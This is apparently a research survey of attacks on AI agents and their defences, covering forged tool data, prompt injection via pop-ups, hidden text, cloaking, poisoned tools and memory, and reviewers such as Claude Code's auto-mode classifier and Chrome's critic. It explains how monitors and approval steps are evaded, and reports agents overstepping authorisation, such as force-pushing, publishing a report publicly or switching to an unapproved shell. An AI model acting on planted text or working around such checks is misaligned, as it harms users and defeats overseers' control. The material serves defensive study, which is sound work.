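The second row shows why forged data can defeat a sensible precaution. The developer had told the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix, and the agents generally refused commands from strangers. The attacker exploited that instruction by putting the maintainer's name in the forged data.

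Human approval did not reliably help. The coding agents asked before running the command, but Claude Code's request described it as the maintainer's suggestion. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on the website but didn't say which button. *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese security company FPT IS, describes a different approval step in Claude in Chrome, in which the user approves a plan before the agent has read the page. The plan therefore can't mention a click that the agent makes only because of what it later reads there.

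ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the click attack. The three vulnerable web agents numbered page elements in order, so an attacker could predict the purchase button's number. Atlas gave each element a random code instead.

According to FPT IS, the team told the vendors about the attacks in January 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, while Nanobrowser did not reply. In July, Choi wrote in *Agent Data Injection* that the click attack still worked on the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8. FPT IS adds that it also worked on Claude Sonnet 5. It quotes Choi telling The Hacker News that month that the vendors had not informed the team of any released or planned fix. Nobody had reported a real attack of this kind by then.

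In the July test, Opus 4.8 recognised the deception only after it had placed the order. It identified the planted review and refused to click "OK" on the confirmation, but that click would only have dismissed the receipt.

### Defences against planted instructions and forged data

To compare defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and kept its 935 planted-instruction attacks. GPT-5.2 powered every agent. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in every condition, while forged data succeeded up to half the time:

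| Defence | How it works | Success of forged data |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on GPT-5.2's own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | One agent plans, and others carry out the plan | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field's name | 28.7% |
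| CaMeL, no policy | A model without tools extracts values from untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks how untrusted data affects decisions | 0.0% |

We can learn little about the added defences from the low figures for planted instructions, because those attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no defence added. Those attacks were also already part of AgentDojo, whereas the team wrote the forged-data attacks for this study. The comparison is good evidence that defences can miss forged data, but Nasr and colleagues' results with adaptive attacks make it weak evidence that GPT-5.2 had solved the older problem of planted instructions.

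Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 forgeries. It scored worse than having no defence, but by only one attack. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the forgeries. An agent that pays the wrong "Alice" when asked to pay Alice appears to be following the request. AlignmentCheck referred the other 14 forgeries to a person but gave the right reason for only one, so the reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

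CaMeL separates the planner from untrusted text even without a policy, and this separation roughly halved the attack success rate. The planner never sees the forged email, but it relies on a second model to identify the sender. The forgery can fool that model too, leaving a false value in an otherwise correct plan.

Choi and colleagues suggest training models and filters to recognise forged structure, and having action checks examine how the agent read its data, but they tested none of these measures. They also did not adapt their forgeries to each defence, so a determined attacker might do better than the table indicates. *PIPES* (2026), a defence that examines individual parts of a tool result, faced a stronger attacker, who could change one part of a result, saw the reasoning of both the agent and the defence, and revised the text after every failure.

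### Random codes and deleted punctuation

Random codes work because an attacker can't predict them. In the team's version, the software adds six random characters to each field's name when the agent runs, so "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2". The prompt includes an instruction to trust only fields with the right ending. If each character is a lower-case letter or a digit, there are about 2.2 billion possible endings. On web pages, the random code replaces the element's number.

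In the tests of single questions, random codes and deleted punctuation had these effects across the six models:

| Defence | JSON, attack success | JSON, accuracy without attack | Web, attack success | Web, accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100.0% | 97.8–100.0% |
| Random codes, attacker doesn't guess | 0.0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0.0% | 97.8–100.0% |
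| Random codes, attacker guesses correctly | 0.0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 60.0–100.0% | 97.8–100.0% |
| Deleting delimiter-like characters | 0.0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0.0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

On web pages, the protection depended on keeping the code secret. When the attacker had the right code, four of the six models were easier to fool than with no defence, perhaps because a matching random code looks like proof that an element is genuine. On JSON, a correct guess hardly helped the attacker. If secrecy were the only protection there, the attacks should have become about as successful as with no defence. The extra warning in the prompt may have provided much of the protection, but Choi and colleagues did not test it on its own.

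Random codes barely reduced most models' accuracy. The exceptions were the two Claude models on JSON, where accuracy fell by seven points for Opus 4.5 and five for Sonnet 4.5. In the full agent tests, utility fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%.

In those agent tests, 28.7% of the attacks still worked despite the random field names. The successful ones mostly added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, if the user asks for the total of all transactions, the agent may include a fake transaction even though the fake's field names have the wrong endings. The defence also needs named fields or numbered elements, so it can't protect free-form text such as Markdown.

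Deleting every character that might serve as a delimiter disrupts the agent's work much more, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. An agent that has to open a link from an email may receive a broken one. Attacks on web pages still succeeded up to 26.7% of the time.

### Tracking where a value came from

Strict CaMeL was the only defence in the agent tests that stopped every forgery, but it reduced utility from 86.5% to 36.5%. It attaches a provenance label to each value and carries the label through later steps, so text from an email's body stays untrusted even if the model mistakes it for a sender's name. The normal version should have caught many of the same attacks, but its code lost the label when a second model extracted a value from a tool result. Choi and colleagues concluded that this was a bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers.

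Another system with strict tracking had a similar drawback. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before reading any tool result, then rejects the plan if untrusted data would control a sensitive action. This reduced the success rate of a standard AgentDojo attack to zero, but enabling the tracking lowered utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang did not test forged metadata.

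Much of this loss occurs because legitimate tasks also depend on outside data. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying an account number. The agent has to read the number from a tool result, so a rule against using outside data in payments would also block the payment the user wants. Girrens and Wang likewise found that their checks rejected many plans for this reason.

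Labelling each field of a tool result separately could reduce the conflict. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes systems that mark everything a tool returns as untrusted, which prevents them from trusting a forged sender field but also from giving a genuine one more weight than the body. Separate labels would let the web shop's agent act on a genuine sender while ignoring a name in the text. Someone would have to decide which fields of each tool to trust, and the labels would have to stay attached to the data whenever a model reworded it. *AGATE* (2026) reports difficulty with the second requirement, because checks that trace data by comparing its content work poorly when the agent rewrites a value or has a legitimate reason to reuse it.

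Progent may be more practical for now. It cut the success rate of forged-data attacks to 22.2% and kept utility at 81.4%, close to the results for random field names. Its policies blocked an attack only when they restricted the value that the attacker had corrupted. Choi and colleagues tested the defences one at a time, so their results don't show how many attacks would get past random field names and a policy together.

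Even when a tool result is labelled with its correct source, its content can be false. In an example from *Beyond Instruction Override*, a November 2026 benchmark, a buyer's evidence in a payment dispute cites a refund policy that doesn't exist, and the agent awards too large a refund. This attack can work even if the evidence is correctly labelled as the buyer's. Attacks of this general kind, which tamper with a decision inside the user's task, succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% of the time with one that restricted the agent's tools. The agent usually called the right tools but passed them the wrong values. To catch the false refund policy, the agent or its guardrail would have to look up the shop's real one.

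## Manipulated web pages, files and tools

An agent chooses its next action based on what it can see, including the buttons on a page, the available tools, the error from its last call, and any notes it kept from earlier sessions. An attacker who can manipulate these can make a harmful action look like the obvious next step. Suppose the web shop's agent searches the web for an error message and opens a page an attacker wrote to match it. The page might cover the answer with a pop-up, contain text that people can't see, or offer the agent a tool.

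Manipulating the web pages, files or tools an agent uses is environment manipulation. It overlaps with prompt injection because the attacker may also plant an instruction, but a button that leads somewhere unexpected can be enough to mislead the agent.

### Google DeepMind's six traps

Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, sort these attacks by the part of the agent they act on:

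| Trap | Acts on | Example | Evidence the paper cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions in page code that browsers don't display | Changed 15–29% of summaries in a test on 280 pages |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | One-sided or authoritative wording | Many experiments on framing and bias, few of them attacks on agents |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False documents in a knowledge base | Over 80% success in tests on several agents |
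| Behavioural control | Action | A fake phone notification | Up to 93% success in an Android test environment |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A false report that makes many trading agents sell at once | Mostly economic theory and past market crashes, with a few laboratory tests |
| Human-in-the-loop | The supervisor | A reassuring summary that hides a harmful step | An incident report and some early arguments |

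Franklin and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. The figures come from different agents and tests, so they don't show which trap is most dangerous. The paper calls the last two categories more theoretical, but Franklin wrote on X, as quoted by The Decoder, that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". Both can be true, since a proof of concept shows only that an attack can work, not how often it works against a product in use. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) turns four of the six categories into test scenarios.

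### Pop-ups

An attacker can interrupt an agent's task with a pop-up containing a button for the agent to click. Experienced users close or ignore such pop-ups, and an operator might assume that an agent will too.

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-ups to 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks from two standard test environments, OSWorld and VisualWebArena. Agents running on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The average share of tasks completed fell from about 35% to 18%, even though clicking the pop-ups did nothing. In a real attack, a click might have installed malware.

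By default, the pop-up's headline restated the user's request, which a real advertiser would rarely know. The team therefore tried two other headlines. The table shows the share of steps in which the agent clicked:

| Headline | OSWorld, screenshots only | OSWorld, screenshots and text | VisualWebArena, screenshots and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
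| A guess at the request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, or labelling the pop-up as an advertisement, reduced clicks by at most a quarter.

Newer models resist blunt instructions much better. In February 2026, Li and colleagues found that three standard injection templates succeeded at most 5% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks reused from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, it also found that every model it tested became easier to attack as the attacker became more capable.

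A malicious pop-up need not contain a blunt instruction. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 pages whose pop-ups look like an ordinary security check, sign-in notice or permission request. The harm comes from the button, which leads to a file download, a fake sign-in form or a page that asks for access. The button's address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a guardrail that reads only screenshots lacks the most important information for detecting the attack.

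The defences included detectors, action checks and warnings in the prompt. For each defence, a second model revised the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's explanations or the agent's responses as feedback. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence raised an alarm. The average success rate was 91.9% across ten defence setups for agents that see only screenshots, and 92.0% across eleven setups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The list gives the label of each button or link but not its destination.

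These rates probably overstate the danger of an ordinary page. Each pop-up had only one button, and the website behind it was just a picture, so the agent had little else to click. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) points out that in earlier tests agents often couldn't dismiss the pop-ups, and gives its own pop-ups a second button that rejects the offer.

An agent can also avoid an attack only because it lacks the skill to reach it. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired each attack with a harmless task that needs the same kind of interaction, and credited an agent with a defence only if it could complete the harmless task. If an attack succeeds on 30 pages out of 100, and the agent can't complete the harmless task on 40 of the other 70, the agent is credited with resisting the attack on the remaining 30.

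In this study, attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time against open-source agents and less often against commercial agents. The figure covers malicious requests from users as well as hostile pages. Both the model and the harness significantly affected the results, so a model that resists attacks in one product may not resist them in another. Some agents behaved unsafely even on pages with no planted instruction or deceptive design.

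Splitting a task among several agents can make attacks more likely to succeed. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes a deceptive web attack that got agents to leak the user's credentials in 96–100% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 leaked them in only 40%, but it lost this resistance when several agents shared the work.

Ordinary businesses use milder versions of these tricks called dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes a shop that adds a donation to the cart without asking, which a filter for planted instructions would not detect. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites an estimate that 11% of shopping sites contain dark patterns. It also cites a test in which deceptive designs misled agents 70% of the time and people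 31% of the time.

### Hidden text and pages served only to agents

A browser does not display all the text in a page's code. It leaves out comments and labels for screen readers, and a designer can hide other text by matching its colour to the background. An agent that reads the code may receive all of this text. Guardrails that rely on a person reviewing the page, or a filter checking a screenshot, can therefore miss text that the agent reads.

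Franklin and colleagues cite results from the WASP benchmark, in which simple planted instructions partly diverted web agents in up to 86% of scenarios, though the agents completed the attacker's whole goal much less often. An agent that works only from screenshots avoids most hidden text, but it can't see where a button leads.

Cloaking means sending different visitors different versions of a page. The site's server uses a visitor's browser details, network address and behaviour to estimate whether the visitor is an agent. It sends likely agents a page that looks the same to a person as the normal one but contains planted instructions. Malicious sites already use cloaking to show security scanners a harmless page.

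Cloaking, in which a site shows different pages to different visitors, defeats any guardrail that relies on another visitor's view of the page. If a scanner or an engineer finds nothing wrong at the same address, that is little evidence that the agent's copy is safe. A filter therefore has to inspect the agent's copy instead of fetching the page again. Franklin and colleagues warn that requiring agents to identify themselves would make cloaking easier.

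### Misleading tool descriptions

An agent reads the descriptions of its available tools before choosing which to call, so a dishonest tool supplier can influence the agent through a tool it never calls. Most of the defences described so far assume that suppliers are honest.

WebMCP lets a web page offer its own tools to a visiting agent. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) measured how often agents called a malicious tool. Attacks that exploited the way pages register tools succeeded 82–100% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly as often as on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks that relied mainly on a misleading description succeeded 0–78% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. Better models may help with misleading descriptions but are unlikely to fix the registration problem. A call to a malicious tool may do no damage by itself, but it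 gives the tool's owner whatever data the agent includes in the call.

### Errors and false confirmations

When a tool fails, a useful agent tries another way. Suppose the web shop's agent can change a server through a deployment tool, which requires an engineer's approval, or through a general shell, which doesn't. If the deployment tool returns an error message containing a suggestion to use the shell, the agent may switch, and nobody approves the change. The attacker could write that message if they supply the tool or control a service it contacts. They could also overload the deployment service to cause a genuine error, which could lead the agent to switch too.

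The approval rule fails here because it applies to one tool, not to the change itself. The Codex sandbox left a similar gap because it covered only Codex's own shell tool.

Researchers have tested this less than pop-ups or planted text. The closest evidence concerns a guardrail's own refusals, which an agent can treat much like errors. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied AttriGuard, which tests whether a proposed tool call depends on outside instructions. When AttriGuard blocked a call, the agent could try another route instead of stopping. In the version tested, a block could also change whether a later sensitive call went through the usual security check, though this finding is exploratory. AttriGuard was still useful overall, reducing the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9% when outside text conflicted with the user's request.

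A false success message can stop an agent too early. *AgentLSD* (2026) tests security agents with traps that fabricate evidence or confirm a wrong answer, and with decoys that waste the agent's effort. One of the pop-ups used to test *Prismata* (2026), a defence for web agents, displays a message that the task is complete. A guardrail that treats a tool's report of success as proof will not detect a false one. After a rollback, the web shop's agent could instead check the error rate through a separate monitoring tool.

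### Poisoned memory

An attack can outlast the session in which it began, because many agents keep notes between sessions or search a shared collection of documents. Suppose the web shop's agent reads an attacker's page on Monday and saves a note that a certain package fixes checkout errors. When the checkout fails again on Friday, the agent retrieves the note, but the page is no longer in its context. A filter that checks only incoming web pages won't check the note, and the agent may trust the note because it wrote it.

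*AI Agent Traps* cites an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of the stored data. The attacker optimised a trigger phrase so that any request containing it would retrieve the poisoned entries, while other requests worked normally. Franklin and colleagues also describe a study in which an attacker with no direct access to the agent's memory poisoned it through a series of ordinary-looking conversations.

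SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface* describes a similar result for document collections, in which five crafted texts per question produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time, even among millions of genuine texts. So few texts can be enough because the model never reads the whole collection. If a system retrieves the five closest matches to a question and the attacker wrote all five, the model reads only the attacker's texts on that question. Adding more genuine documents helps only if some of them match the question better than the attacker's do.

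### What researchers have found on the live web

The experiments above took place in test environments. In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2–3 billion pages a month. Software first looked for common injection phrases, and most of the matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Gemini then classified each match by intent, and people reviewed the results.

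The rest included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and text meant to keep agents away. One page was designed to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude and often looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

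Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases and 22 techniques for building or hiding injected text. One scam page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy a subscription or delete a database.

The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). These shares are close to 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, so the sample may be small. Over a third of the injections used plain visible text, which suggests many authors don't bother to hide them.

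Unit 42 says that attackers are "actively" using these methods, but it knows of no confirmed case in which one worked against a deployed advertising reviewer. Google also reports attempts but no victims. The two reports are good evidence that people are planting instructions for agents, but weak evidence about how much harm has resulted. Both could also have missed serious attacks. Google's archive leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and a site that shows malicious instructions only to agents could have shown the archive's crawler a harmless page.

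Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security firm Forcepoint published similar evidence in the same week as Google. The threat may have grown since then. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

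Operators can also change the agent's surroundings to limit the damage from a successful trap. Each of these measures works against only some traps.

**Isolated execution** means running the agent in a sandbox, such as a disposable virtual machine with copies of only the files the task needs. If instructions on a web page cause the agent to delete everything, only the copies in the sandbox are lost. But a sandbox doesn't protect accounts that the agent has logged into, so the agent can still be manipulated into buying something with the user's card.

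**Limits on outgoing connections** stop stolen data from leaving. The operator lists the addresses the agent may contact, and a program outside the agent blocks the rest. The web shop's agent might need only the shop's own servers and one software repository. The limit fails if the agent can post data on an approved site where an attacker can read it. Letting the agent read from any web address is also unsafe, because it can leak a password by putting it into the address it requests.

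**Pinning tool descriptions** protects against a supplier who swaps in a new description after approval. A reviewer reads the description, and software stores its hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the text does. Before each session, the software recomputes the hash and blocks the tool if it has changed. Pinning doesn't catch a lie the reviewer missed, or a change in what the tool does while its description stays the same. It also doesn't suit WebMCP, where the agent may first encounter a page's tools in the middle of a task.

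**Separate sessions** keep hostile text away from powerful tools. One session, with no access to the shop's servers, could read the web and return only a version number in a fixed format. A second session would use that number to carry out the repair. Starting each session with an empty memory also prevents a page read on Monday from affecting work on Friday. However, the agent then loses useful experience, and the version number may still be wrong.

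Wu and colleagues also tested changes inside the harness. Filtering what the agent perceives on a page and tying its plans to the user's goal both helped against hostile pages. Franklin and colleagues suggest reputation scores for websites and standards for marking content meant for AI, but did not test either.

### Chrome's design

Google combines several of these ideas in Chrome's browsing agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the full design. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe:

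1. The planner, a Gemini model, proposes the sites it needs. A separate gating function decides which are relevant. It might allow the agent to read the recipe site, and to both read and act on the grocery shop's site.
2. Chrome withholds content from other sites, including advertisements that the recipe page embeds in frames.
3. While the planner reads a page, a classifier checks it for planted instructions and can prevent actions based on them.
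4. The planner proposes an action, such as adding flour to the cart. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It can reject the action and send feedback to the planner, which tries again or returns control to the user.
5. If the agent is about to open a new site, a version of the critic first checks that the site is relevant. If the planner wrote the address itself, ordinary code allows it only if it is a known public address, because a made-up one could contain private data.
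6. Chrome asks the user before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. The agent should also pause before a purchase, payment or message.

Chrome defines sites by origin, roughly the part of a web address that identifies the server. Let R be the set of origins the agent may read, and W the smaller set on which it may also act. Under the full design, the agent can carry data from origin s to origin t only if

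s ∈ R and t ∈ W

A hijacked agent therefore can't take data from the user's bank if the bank is outside R, and can't send anything to the attacker's site if that site is outside W. This protection works even if the attack isn't recognised, as long as the gating function chooses the right origins.

Under the rule, Chrome would hide a pop-up in an advertiser's frame from the planner. If the attacker put the pop-up into the shop's own page, it would reach the planner, but the critic would still have to approve the new site behind the button. Checking origins doesn't help if the whole attack takes place on one site. A product review and the "Buy" button usually share an origin, as do a social network's private messages and public posts.

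Protection in those cases depends on the critic and the user's confirmation. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so an instruction planted in the page can't reach it directly. But the planner, which chooses the action, has read the page. If a false listing leads it to rate a bad product as the best match for the user's request, "add this product to the cart" will look reasonable to the critic, which has too little information to detect that the listing is false.

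Chrome's first version tracked only W, so it had no list of sites that the agent could read but not act on. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again named the critic, the limits on origins and the user's oversight as the three main protections, but did not say whether Chrome had added that list. Chrome's history now also marks pages that the agent opened in the background, which would help a user work out where the agent went wrong. Google tests the system with automatically generated malicious sites and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaches. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate.

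## Checking each action before it runs

In Chrome's browsing agent, a second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal. Coding agents now use similar models to review actions that users previously reviewed themselves.

A reviewer that sees the proposed command and the user's request, but not the logs, can at least check whether the user asked for the action. It can't do this from the command alone, and if it also reads the logs, text planted in them may mislead it as well as the agent.

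### Approval by people

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of whole plans.

People who approve nearly every command may still be reviewing carefully, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of requests, a rate that can't be due to fatigue because the reviewer is a program. A better test of whether people are careful is to show them a command they should reject.

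Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

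| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode.

Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers rejected about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more earlier prompts, but even early in a session they rejected only about 17%.

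The study has limits. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer guarding a company's database might read commands more carefully. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not apply to a harmful repair that looks like a valid one. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that approval fatigue is real, but points to the 11% that auto mode missed and asks for more independent confirmation.

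Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison is weak evidence because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. It is also limited because a model graded the harm and the sample included only flagged sessions.

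Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. Without an automatic reviewer, the actions of these users' agents would often go unchecked.

### How auto mode decides

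In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach the classifier, a separate language model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default). According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's rules for allowing, denying or asking about particular actions. It then lets through read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory. The rest, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier.

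Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first answers with a single token, to block or allow, and leans towards blocking. If it would block, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
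|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. With only 52 cases of overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

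The classifier's written rules try to define consent. Anthropic's configuration guide puts them in this order:

1. A hard denial blocks the action, whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data such as code or passwords to outsiders.
2. A soft denial blocks other destructive actions by default.
3. An exception can cancel a soft denial for a routine pattern.
4. An explicit request can also cancel a soft denial, but only if the user directly described that exact action.

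To run an action covered by a hard denial, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a hard denial is a sentence that a model interprets and can misapply. An administrator can also accidentally remove the built-in hard denial by writing a new list that omits the defaults. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate permission rule, which ordinary code applies before the classifier runs.

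Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I review". The classifier rereads the conversation for each check and enforces these limits. However, a limit is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it.

### Why the classifier doesn't read tool results

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and any of the agent's tool calls that aren't simple lookups. Claude Code removes tool results and the agent's own messages from the classifier's input.

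Tool results are the main route for an attacker's text, so leaving them out of the classifier's input keeps that text from reaching it directly. If a planted instruction in a file leads the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger's server, the classifier can still detect that the user didn't ask for this, even though it never receives the file. Including the agent's messages is also risky, since a misled agent could write a convincing justification for its action. A separate filter on incoming text warns the agent about suspicious content.

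Anthropic also found that this shorter input worked better. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier less accurate on overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it. In the web shop, it can't check whether a proposed rollback fits the logs. It may block the rollback because the operator never named it, but if the operator believes the same false diagnosis and asks for that exact rollback, the request counts as explicit consent.

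Ordinary code gives the classifier a few facts that don't depend on the agent's account of the situation. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks what would be lost and tells the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public.

Outside text can still reach the classifier through CLAUDE.md, the file that holds the project's standing instructions. Anyone who gets an edit to that file accepted can put text in front of both the agent and the classifier. However, Claude Code ignores classifier settings stored in the project folder, because a malicious project could otherwise include rules that approve its own attack.

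Delegation creates another gap. When an agent assigns work to a second agent, its instruction replaces the user's message, so the second agent's actions can look fully authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, but finding a problem then only adds a warning to the report.

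OpenAI made the opposite choice about tool results. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer for Codex receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing information. It could check where job abc123 came from, but an attacker's text can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks involving malicious code, stolen secrets or uploads. In adversarial testing, it could still be misled into approving commands. These figures don't show which design is better, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different models and test cases.

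Neither reviewer checks every action. OpenAI's receives only actions that need to leave the sandbox. In Claude Code, a narrow rule that allows a trusted command also allows dangerous arguments to that command without review, unless the user sets Claude Code to send every shell command to the classifier.

### Apollo Research's tests

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks attacking auto mode, mainly by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions (Apollo Research, *Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

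Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The unseen attacks are better evidence because Anthropic could tune the classifier to the shared ones. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the unseen attacks. If that rate also started at 12%, the new rate would be about 8%, the sum of 6% (half of 12%) and 1.8% (2% of the remaining 88%).

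Anthropic points out that the 7% is not a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed these synthetic attacks to find weaknesses. A determined attacker could also succeed more often than that. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described how an outside researcher got harmful code past auto mode. In a few runs, auto mode then blocked the agent's own attempt to stop that code.

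Apollo's list of open questions includes when to intervene. A reviewer that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop a lot of harmless work. If it waits until the agent runs or publishes the change, it has fewer chances to prevent harm.

### What follows a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

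False alarms do much less harm if the agent can continue after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer refused 7, and the agent found another way in 4 cases and asked the user in the other 3. But when AttriGuard blocked a call in Ahad and colleagues' tests, the agent might or might not still achieve what the user had authorised.

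To stop a misled agent from trying again and again, Claude Code's auto mode pauses after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in one session. The user then has to approve actions manually, and approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. If no user is present, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. OpenAI's Codex stops the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

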